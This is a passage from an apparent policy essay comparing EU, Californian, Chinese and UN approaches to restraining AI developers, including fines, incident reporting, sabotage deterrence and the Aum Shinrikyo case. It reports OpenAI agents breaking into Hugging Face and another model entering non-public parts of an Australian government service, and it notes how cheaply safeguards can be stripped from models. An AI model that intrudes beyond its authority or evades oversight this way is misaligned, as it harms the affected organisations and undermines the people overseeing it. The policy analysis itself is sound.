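Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document how the models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models released earlier have until August 2027 to comply. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, so notice can be due before training ends.

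The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. This is far more than California can do. But a developer does not need permission to release a model, so the Commission may discover that it is dangerous only after its release. The Commission also tends to work slowly. It fined the social network X €120 million under a different law in December 2025, two years after opening formal proceedings.

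The Act applies to foreign companies if they put a model on the EU market, and most of them must appoint a representative in the EU. A developer might argue that a research model it has never released, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, is not on the market.

The EU exempts developers who publish their model's weights from some documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk. That exemption matters less than the threshold for training compute. By Epoch AI's estimate, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with just over half the compute of the EU's threshold and a seventeenth of California's. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, but SB 53 gives California no such power.

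Neither the EU's law nor California's does much about people who alter a published model. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards can take about a thousandth of the original computing power. California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used over 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, which probably also excludes people who only remove safeguards.

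Europe's strict rules are limited evidence of how governments treat developers at home, because most of the companies affected are American or Chinese. When the Act was under negotiation in 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models underlying AI products and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany had the most to lose from binding rules because they were home to Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two start-ups that Europeans most hoped would compete with OpenAI. The binding rules survived despite these objections.

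### How large the fines are

The AI Act bases fines on a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, so a fine in December 2026 would depend on turnover in 2025, when OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion.

| Law | Maximum fine for OpenAI | Share of 2025 revenue | Time OpenAI took to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.008% | 40 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.023% | 2 hours |
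| AI Act | $390 million | 3% | 11 days |

The maximum European penalty is 390 times California's, and the difference grows with the developer's revenue. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, SB 53's maximum would fall to 0.002 per cent of revenue, while the AI Act's would still be 3 per cent, or $1.5 billion.

To take an invented figure, suppose a company could earn an extra $100 million by skipping the required tests and releasing a model a month early. Under the earlier rule, a penalty deters if its probability times its size exceeds the gain. A single SB 53 fine would be too small even if the company were certain to pay it. California would have to penalize over a hundred violations in the same release to exceed the gain. The AI Act's fine would deter the company if it thought it had more than about a one in four chance of paying the maximum. Regulators rarely impose the maximum,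 so the threat of losing the European market may matter more than the fine.

Even the largest fine European law allows would cost OpenAI only about $400 million. California's threshold for a catastrophic risk is $1 billion in damage, and a pandemic would cost far more. A fine of that size makes sense as a penalty for withholding information, which is mostly what these laws punish, but not as a deterrent to a developer who thinks a risky release will beat the competition.

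### China's registration system

China has regulated chatbots for longer than California or the EU. Since August 2023, a company whose generative AI could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register before offering it to the public. Provincial offices of the Cyberspace Administration test the models, partly by asking them thousands of questions. The national standard lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. Hundreds of services have registered.

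The agency enforces these rules. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, it reported acting against more than 3,500 apps and other products, including unregistered ones. Chinese officials can therefore keep a model from the public until it passes a test, which no American official can do under the laws described here. But Chinese officials would need a different test to find out whether the model could help make a pathogen.

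The registration rules exempt research and internal use, so they would not have covered the OpenAI agents either. They also apply only to services in mainland China, and publishing weights for foreigners to download may not count as offering one. This helps explain how China can control its chatbots tightly and still be the main source of strong open models. The government's AI safety framework mentions misuse in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is guidance and not law.

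On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could close the gap by applying to models during training. But the State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for both 2023 and 2024 and no law followed, so the announcement is weak evidence that one will come soon.

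Foreign governments may doubt whether a Chinese regulator would enforce such a law against a favoured company. The Cyberspace Administration answers to the Communist Party and could not overrule Party leaders who wanted a model released. Local officials may also protect a developer because they gain from the investment it brings. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and tampered with monitoring. The central government made progress after it sent its own inspectors. As the Asia Society points out, China also lacks an agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models, so central inspectors for AI would have to start almost from nothing.

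Asking for an independent AI regulator may be a mistake. China's civil nuclear regulator is not independent of the Party, but its staff are competent and international inspectors visit some of the country's plants. A similar arrangement for AI would let foreigners check the results of regulation without trusting the regulator's motives.

American regulators are not well protected from politics. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic.

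### Companies that help write the rules

One explanation for weak American rules is that the companies write them. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the White House Accord at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting at the White House but did not sign, and they faced no consequences.

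On 16 October, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators of AI models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

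A court would probably struggle to establish in a few days that a catastrophe was imminent, especially if the developer held most of the evidence. Still, the bill would explicitly let the federal government block a model for safety reasons, a power SB 53 does not give California. The leak shows that a developer tried to set the terms of its own regulation, but not that it wanted to avoid regulation altogether.

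Developers also disagree with each other and change their minds. OpenAI opposed SB 53, whereas Anthropic endorsed it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training. It wanted the reporting duty to cover conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information, which is close to what its own agents had done. OpenAI had already disclosed the incident by then, so it had little to lose from the request, but the change would make its competitors report similar incidents.

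Companies therefore influence regulation but do not fully control it. Their influence is strongest over details that few voters notice, such as the definition of an incident or the size of a fine, and those details largely determine whether a law restrains anyone.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The opposite view is that governments can coerce AI companies whenever they care enough. The best evidence is the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

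The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority in the September appeals court ruling accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

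China has coerced its companies more abruptly. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share offering, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised the regulators in a speech.

These cases show that governments have the power to restrain developers. A government that can cut off a leading developer's contracts or cancel a $34 billion share sale could also stop a training run in a known data centre. But restraining dangerous development would require a much larger sacrifice than punishing one company. The Pentagon lost one supplier and could turn to OpenAI, Google or xAI. To restrain dangerous development, a government would have to hold back all of these companies together, including its own suppliers, and give up some economic growth and military advantage. It may be unwilling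 to do this even if it readily punishes a single company.

The Pentagon case may even make developers less careful. The court treated Anthropic's continuing influence over its models as a threat, but a developer needs some influence over a model to notice misuse, fix a dangerous fault or withdraw the model. Other companies can also see that they may lose government business if they refuse a dangerous use. That loss is reasonable if the military is right that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to fight, but it leaves open who restrains the government.

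A government would give better evidence that it is willing to restrain its developers if it ordered a leading one to delay a profitable model because the model was dangerous. The nearest American case is a 2026 export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, for fear that foreign adversaries and others would get around its safeguards. The order was costly to a major company, but it targeted foreigners and did not require the model to be safer for everyone else. The FTC's subpoenas are more promising because they concern safety incidents at companies the government otherwise wants to succeed. They would be stronger evidence if the agency then issued an order that slowed a release.

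### What happens when a developer moves

A developer that dislikes its host's rules can threaten to leave. Moving from California to Texas would be fairly easy, but it might achieve little. SB 53 does not say that a developer must be based in California, although a court would presumably require some connection to the state, such as customers there. New York's law covers models that developers build, release or operate in the state. A company also cannot get under California's $500 million revenue threshold by putting its research into a small subsidiary, because the state counts affiliates' revenue together.

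Moving a frontier developer to another country is harder. The developer would need tens of thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and hundreds of specialists willing to emigrate, and the United States could refuse to license the export of the chips. The company could transfer its model weights abroad in minutes, however, so it could keep its existing models while it rebuilt the rest.

The country a developer leaves may also object. The founders of Manus, a Chinese AI company, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced a review of whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on exports and foreign investment. But China had a strong motive to keep the technology, and a host that saw a developer only as a danger might be glad to see it leave.

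Countries where the developer sells can still reach it. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance left China in 2017, moved between several countries and for years declined to say where its headquarters were. But it kept serving American customers, and in 2023 it pleaded guilty to breaking US laws on money laundering and sanctions and agreed to pay more than $4 billion. Its founder went to prison for four months. This is encouraging for governments with large markets, but the plea came six years after Binance left China, and in that time it had become the world's biggest exchange.

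A company can avoid the AI Act's fines by leaving the European market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, so it is largest relative to European sales for companies that sell little in Europe, which can also withdraw most easily. If Europe provides 20 per cent of a company's revenue, the fine equals 15 per cent of a year's European sales. If Europe provides 2 per cent, the fine equals 150 per cent, and the company might do better to leave.

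A developer's withdrawal from a market works as a safety measure only if its model stays out too. Meta's licence for some of its Llama models excluded people and companies based in the EU, but anyone with a copy of a model could share it. Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, but the company's published weights could still be downloaded. European and American governments have nothing to fine and no sales to stop if a developer publishes its model for free from a lenient country and does not need customers in Europe or America.

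## Whether rival great powers will act together against private actors

The United States and China host most of the leading developers, and neither has agreed to limit its own AI for the other's sake. They might still act together against criminals and terrorists. Such groups would threaten both countries if they got dangerous models, and neither country gives up an advantage over the other by stopping them.

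### Shared enemies and sheltered firms

Rival great powers have cooperated against private actors before. From late 2008, Chinese, Russian and NATO warships all patrolled the Gulf of Aden against Somali pirates. They had a shared interest in doing so because the pirates attacked everyone's merchant ships and made no money for any great power.

Fentanyl is a less encouraging case. Chinese companies make many of the chemicals that Mexican gangs turn into the drug. Beijing suspended anti-drug cooperation in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and resumed it after a summit in November 2023. In September 2026 the White House welcomed new Chinese controls on two more of the chemicals, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China is willing to restrain these private sellers, but it has also used its help as leverage.

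Whether two rival governments need a treaty to restrain their own developers depends partly on what restraint costs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that careless developers in each country cause $30 billion of expected damage a year at home and the same amount in the other country. If restraining its own developers costs a government $20 billion, it gains $10 billion by doing so whatever the other does, and the two need no treaty. If restraint costs $50 billion, a government that acts alone loses $20 billion. If both act, each gains $10 billion, but each would gain $30 billion if only the other acted, so they face the same prisoner's dilemma as they would over an arms limit.

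Arresting people who use AI to attack banks would probably require little sacrifice from rival powers. Stopping the publication of strong models would require a large sacrifice from China, whose companies use them to win foreign users. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of depending on a few American firms. The United States also protects its firms, and its 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged American open models for their "geostrategic value".

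### May: a protocol against "nonstate actors"

President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, five weeks after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Bessent also said keeping the United States' lead was "of utmost importance", and doubted that China would be discussing AI if it were ahead, according to a Reuters story carried by TechCentral.

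China's foreign ministry confirmed less, saying on 19 May only that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Neither government appears to have published a protocol. Bessent's aim made sense for a closed model like Mythos, which a criminal would have to steal, but not for the Chinese models that anyone could already download.

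MacCarthy and Schonander wanted a modest dialogue in which technical officials would share their methods for testing models and reducing risks, and neither side would make its precautions depend on the other's. Their example is a 2024 declaration in which Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a policy each government already favoured for its own reasons. MacCarthy and Schonander also advised against pressing China to restrict open models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its companies, and the United States puts no such limits on its own.

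This is realistic advice for starting talks, but parallel action works only for the easy precautions, which each side would take anyway. It does not cover open weights, the easiest way for a private group to obtain a capable model.

### September: a dialogue and an incident channel

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held the first talks during trade consultations in New York. The United States proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Before meeting Xi in Washington on 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice.

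This time both governments issued written statements, which are nearly identical and are quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November, and agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement called it AI.

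The agreed passages did not mention private developers or open weights, and no longer mentioned the "nonstate actors" of May. They were statements of intent, with no inspections or penalties. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned against allowing the dialogue "to drift toward global governance".

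The channel could still be useful when a private developer loses control of its system. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an American attack, and a quick call could have prevented retaliation. But Washington might learn of a similar incident too late to warn anyone, since California's officials decided that their law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

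### November: guardrails in Shenzhen

Bessent expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary of the plans listed neither, according to EconoTimes. By 17 November the governments had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). They still agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump gave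 no details of the guardrails.

Bessent made the most specific claim in a television interview the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side had explained how this would work by 28 November. Even if both sides keep to the agreement, it restrains armies but not private developers.

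Bessent did mention Chinese models that attackers were using, but as a reason to compete. He said the best defence against these "dangerous" models was for American laboratories to keep their lead (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the six months after May, the public commitments moved away from private actors, although private attackers were using AI more. The leaders planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

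### The United Nations in 2026

On 11 September, the 25th anniversary of the 2001 attacks, the Security Council adopted a presidential statement on terrorism. Such a statement needs the agreement of all fifteen members, but unlike a Chapter VII resolution, it cannot impose legal duties. The Council expressed deep concern about terrorists' growing use of new technologies, including drones and the internet, and urged states to cooperate against it, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026). Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones* quotes a passage that names AI, though it calls the text a press statement. Agreeing on even this non-binding text took reportedly tense talks, partly over the wording on technology (Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026)).

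The statement concerned the people who misuse technology, not the companies that develop it. Those companies appeared before the Council on 23 September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and later a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

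Others at the meeting feared that safety rules would protect the leading companies. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Despite these disagreements, states might agree to ban AI-assisted biological weapons, because they already have a duty to prohibit such weapons, but they probably would not agree to limit open weights.

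Secretary-General António Guterres went further in a Council debate on 24 November. He said accountability "must also reach the companies that build these systems", as it does in aviation and medicine, and warned that non-state armed groups could obtain military AI. He wanted common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of checking risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The Secretary-General can bring a matter to the Council but has no power to make it act.

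Two assessments suggest that the UN Security Council would struggle to act on dangerous AI. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) finds that divisions among the permanent members have limited agreement on formal texts about technology. Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published in September, concludes that the permanent members lack the consensus needed even for a dedicated AI body or a new agenda item. It adds that the Council has not worked out when AI would amount to a threat to the peace, a finding required for action under Chapter VII. *Aware but Unwired* recommends regular briefings and better use of existing expert groups.

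Neither conclusion rules out a binding resolution, which needs votes rather than a permanent body. But governments that cannot agree to make AI a regular agenda item are unlikely to agree on what every country must prohibit.

### What was different in 2004

The Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously, and both the United States and Russia sponsored it. Each had recent reasons to fear terrorists. Chechen militants had seized a Moscow theatre in October 2002, and about 130 hostages died in the siege and rescue. The permanent members also had little to lose, since they kept their own nuclear weapons and none had an industry selling such weapons to the public. Even so, China insisted on removing an American proposal for intercepting cargoes at sea.

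The same powers now have more at stake. American companies earn billions from AI, Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, and both governments want AI for their armed forces. When the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing the subject. Cooperation has weakened on older dangers too. In 2009 the Council unanimously created a panel of experts to monitor sanctions on North Korea, but in March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal.

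A disaster could quickly lead rival powers to act together. The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, its broad order against terrorist financing, 17 days after the September 11 attacks. It might move just as fast after an AI-assisted attack that frightened every permanent member. It could then restrict later models, but the model used in the attack might already be on thousands of computers.

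### Sanctions and countermeasures

If a government shelters a dangerous project and diplomacy fails, other states can try sanctions first. They can stop selling chips to the developer, freeze its money abroad or punish companies that do business with it. The United States put the Chinese developer Z.ai, then usually called Zhipu, on its export blacklist in January 2025. The restrictions may have slowed the company, but they did not stop it from publishing two models close to the frontier, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

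International law also permits countermeasures against a state that breaches its duty of due diligence. Once it has shown a breach, a victim state may, for example, suspend a trade concession it would otherwise owe the other state. States have agreed that they should not knowingly let people use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts, but Security Council Report notes that victims must show at least that the host state knew of the activity and tolerated it. Such knowledge would be hard to prove if the host government never inspects its developers.

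### Force and the "unwilling or unable" doctrine

The UN Charter generally prohibits force against another state, except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack. Some governments argue that self-defence also allows strikes on a private group in another country if the host is unwilling or unable to stop it. The United States used this argument in 2014 to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Only a minority of states have openly endorsed the doctrine. Critics say it lets powerful countries decide for themselves when they may use force inside weaker ones.

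The doctrine would fit an AI developer badly even if every state accepted it. It applies to private groups that have carried out an armed attack or are about to. A laboratory that trains a risky model has attacked nobody, and its staff may believe that the model is safe. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a future danger, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that the bombing led Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme.

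Sabotage is less visible than bombing, and a state can deny it. The computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them, and the worm spread to computers in many other countries.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a theory of deterrence based on such attacks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that the threat of sabotage would discourage every state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

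Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a rival could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. It could then attack a data centre's power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, the data centre itself. To limit escalation, they want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities. They treat terrorists as a separate problem and argue that rivals share an interest in guarding chips and weights from them, much as they guard nuclear material.

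The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on detection. Satellites can detect a missile launch but not a better algorithm, so a government would have to guess how far its rival had progressed. If it expected to notice too late, it would have a reason to strike early, and the rival would have a reason to hide its work. The targets would be private data centres, but the rival government might regard an attack on one as an attack on the country.

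Even a small risk of war can outweigh the benefit of sabotaging a dangerous project. Suppose a project has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and sabotage would cut that to 1 per cent. If a war between nuclear powers would be as bad as the catastrophe, sabotage would do more harm than good if it had more than a 1 per cent chance of starting such a war.

That chance would be much lower if the host were a small country that no great power protected, especially if Washington and Beijing agreed to act. They could probably succeed without violence, by jointly cutting off the host's access to chips and banking. But if either protected the host, the other would again risk a wider war. Force also cannot destroy a published model, because copies would survive in the attackers' own countries.

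## Whether a global sovereign would reach further

A world government could send police to close a dangerous laboratory instead of bombing or sabotaging it. No foreign state could refuse them entry, and no rival power could retaliate. But to prove the Leviathan argument, its defenders have to show both that interstate order has gaps and that a global sovereign would close them.

A global sovereign would remove the problem of unwilling states. This would help most with frontier developers, which governments can find but may not want to restrain. It would help much less where governments are willing to enforce rules but unable to. A global sovereign's officers would find it as hard as national officers do to locate a downloaded model in somebody's flat.

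Existing states offer some evidence, since each is already sovereign over its own territory. Japan in the early 1990s was rich and orderly, with one national government and strict gun laws. A religious group there still made nerve agents, used them against individual enemies and carried out two mass attacks with sarin.

### Aum Shinrikyo's weapons

Shoko Asahara founded Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga school in 1984, and it gained legal recognition as a religious body in 1989 (Schreiber 2026, *Could the Aum Supreme Truth’s deadly attack on the Tokyo subway*). By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan (Bleek, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). Estimates of its wealth range from $200 million to $1.5 billion. In 1989 members strangled a follower who wanted to leave, and they later killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Asahara preached that the end of the world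 was near, and after losing badly in the 1990 parliamentary elections, he decided to hasten it.

The group tried biological weapons first. In 1990 members sprayed a liquid meant to contain botulinum toxin near the parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Bleek cites an estimate that they made 450 tonnes of the liquid. It harmed nobody, not even a member who reportedly fell into a tank of it. The authorities did not notice the attacks.

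In 1993 the group sprayed anthrax from the roof of its eight-storey building in Tokyo. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reports that neighbours made 118 complaints about the smell in one day. The group had already refused to let officials inspect the building, so the officials photographed the mist and refrigerated a sample of the fluid. The local authorities did not agree to have the sample tested for microbes until 1999. The anthrax turned out to be a strain that vets use to vaccinate animals.

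The chemical programme was more successful. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Olson, 1999) reports that the group built a plant near Mount Fuji designed to make thousands of kilograms of the nerve agent sarin a year, with equipment it had bought openly. On 27 June 1994 members released sarin from a truck in the city of Matsumoto, beside the homes of three judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the group. Seven people died, and an eighth died in 2008 after 14 years in a coma. *Other Violent Incidents*, from Japan's Ministry of Justice, puts the number of injured at about 140, a figure from the criminal trials, but other counts are several times higher.

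On 20 March 1995, five members of Aum Shinrikyo used umbrella tips to puncture bags of sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. The trains were converging on the government district during the morning rush hour. The ministry counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, though some later accounts give 14 dead.

### Why the weapons killed so few

The subway attack could have been far worse. Chemical weapons experts told American investigators that a better batch of sarin and a better way of spreading it could easily have killed tens of thousands, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). The attack also fell on a Monday before a public holiday, and Schreiber notes that many office workers had taken the day off.

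The group no longer had the truck sprayer it had used in Matsumoto. Two weeks after that attack, police came to the gates of the Mount Fuji compound because of a strange smell nearby. The group turned them away, but apparently destroyed the sprayer in case they came back. If the Senate investigators are right about this, the visit may have saved many lives even though the police found nothing.

The biological attacks failed more completely because the group used a harmless strain of anthrax, made it far too dilute, and sprayed it with a device that kept breaking down. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study based on interviews with members, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon (Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)). The head of Aum's biological programme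 had studied viruses, not bacteria.

An AI model might have corrected some of the group's mistakes, but it could not have given the members laboratory practice. Bleek warns against generalising from a single case, especially one this strange, and thinks later groups may be less clumsy.

### What the police knew

The police had good evidence against Aum months before the subway attack. After Matsumoto, they initially suspected a local man who kept chemicals at home and had been the first to report the gas. But within a month, Schreiber writes, they had traced purchases of sarin ingredients to one of Aum's front companies. By early August 1994 they knew that one of the injured was a judge hearing a case involving the group. On 16 November the national police laboratory confirmed that soil from near the compound contained traces of sarin.

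The police set a raid for 22 March 1995. Aum attacked two days earlier, 124 days after the laboratory result. Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw the investigation, explained the delay in a 2025 book, which Nippon.com reviews in *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* The police feared that officers would die if they raided a sarin plant. They needed protective clothing from the Defence Agency and had to consult prosecutors. Only three prefectural forces had jurisdiction over Aum. The National Police Agency wanted to use detectives from Tokyo, but it knew of no Aum crime there until members kidnapped a notary's official in February 1995.

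Hughes (1998), in *Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, the changing nature of terrorism*, explains that the security agencies had spent the Cold War watching communists, and that the Public Security Investigation Agency had no section for religious groups. Aum also had some warning of the raid. Newspapers had reported the sarin traces on 1 January, and six Aum followers were serving in the Tokyo police.

Japan was willing and able, in the usual sense, to stop Aum. Nobody disputed its authority over the compound, and within six months of the attack the police had searched about 300 places and arrested nearly 400 members. Before the attack, the police had been slow to act on what they knew, partly because Japan had divided them into districts. A world government would also have to divide its police, into many more districts working in many more languages.

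The case does not show that sovereignty is useless. Plots that police stop early attract less attention than plots that succeed, so famous cases make police forces look worse than they are. A government with less respect for religious freedom might have raided the compound in November. But Aum was easier to notice than most hidden groups would be. It had a factory, thousands of members and neighbours who complained about the smell, whereas a few people with a downloaded model might have none of these.

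### One law and one police file

A defender of the Leviathan argument can reply that even an imperfect global sovereign would apply one law everywhere, leave no havens and keep its intelligence in one place. Aum's activities abroad partly support this reply. Members tested sarin on sheep at a remote Australian ranch, went to Zaire in search of the Ebola virus and bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. In September 1993, two months after the anthrax attack, two of them pleaded guilty in Perth to carrying dangerous chemicals on an aeroplane. A single police force might have connected that case with the smell in Tokyo. The journalist David Kaplan, whom Schreiber interviewed, says that even after the raids Japan angered the American and Australian police by failing to share intelligence.

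However, governments can share police files without merging. Only a global sovereign could police places whose governments refuse to help, and the value of that depends on how many dangerous groups are there. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 groups are trying to cause a disaster. Willing governments stop 90 per cent of the groups on their territory, and unwilling ones stop 10 per cent. Each remaining group has an independent 1 per cent chance of succeeding.

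| Groups in unwilling states | Groups that nobody stops | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26 | 23% |
| 2 | 11.6 | 11% |
| None, under a sovereign that stops 90% everywhere | 10 | 10% |

A global sovereign would more than halve the risk if a fifth of the groups developing dangerous AI are in havens, but would hardly change it if only 2 per cent are. In the second case, raising the success rate of ordinary police from 90 to 95 per cent would reduce the risk much more, and would not require a world government.

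### What watching everyone would require

Bostrom, whose vulnerable world hypothesis underlies much of this debate, describes what nearly perfect prevention might look like. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that face in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies the wearer's activity and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station watches the recording. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Other people and programs monitor the officers to prevent abuse.

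Bostrom calculates that watching everyone in the world would take less than 1 per cent of world output if it cost about $140 per person per year. He gives the $140 as a price at which the system would become affordable, not as an estimate of its cost. For today's population of about 8.3 billion, the total would be roughly $1.2 trillion a year.

AI has probably made that price easier to reach. If a tag records one image a second for 16 waking hours a day, and a model uses 250 tokens per image, the model would process about 5.3 billion tokens per person per year. The attack costs that the UK's AI Security Institute published for two Chinese open models imply prices of about 1.2 cents per million tokens for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 46 cents for GLM-5.2. At those prices, the analysis would cost about $63 per person per year with DeepSeek, which is already below Bostrom's figure, and about $2,400 with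 GLM. However, the prices are for text, and the totals leave out the tags, the data connections and the police.

False alarms could be a bigger obstacle than computing costs. If the system wrongly flagged each person once a year and an officer spent five minutes on each alarm, it would need about 380,000 officers, which the world could afford. If it wrongly flagged each person once a day, it would need about 140 million. Even at the yearly rate, if one person in a million were a real plotter and set off one alarm a year, only about one alarm in a million would be real, and tired officers might well dismiss it.

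The tags would also be a poor defence against some of the dangers of AI. Bostrom points out that they could capture whatever people type, so encryption would not protect a plotter. But an AI agent can work for days on a rented server without further input from its user, and a system that has escaped human control would not be wearing a tag. To detect these dangers, the authorities would have to monitor people and also computers, including privately owned machines able to run a dangerous model.

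### Power without an exit

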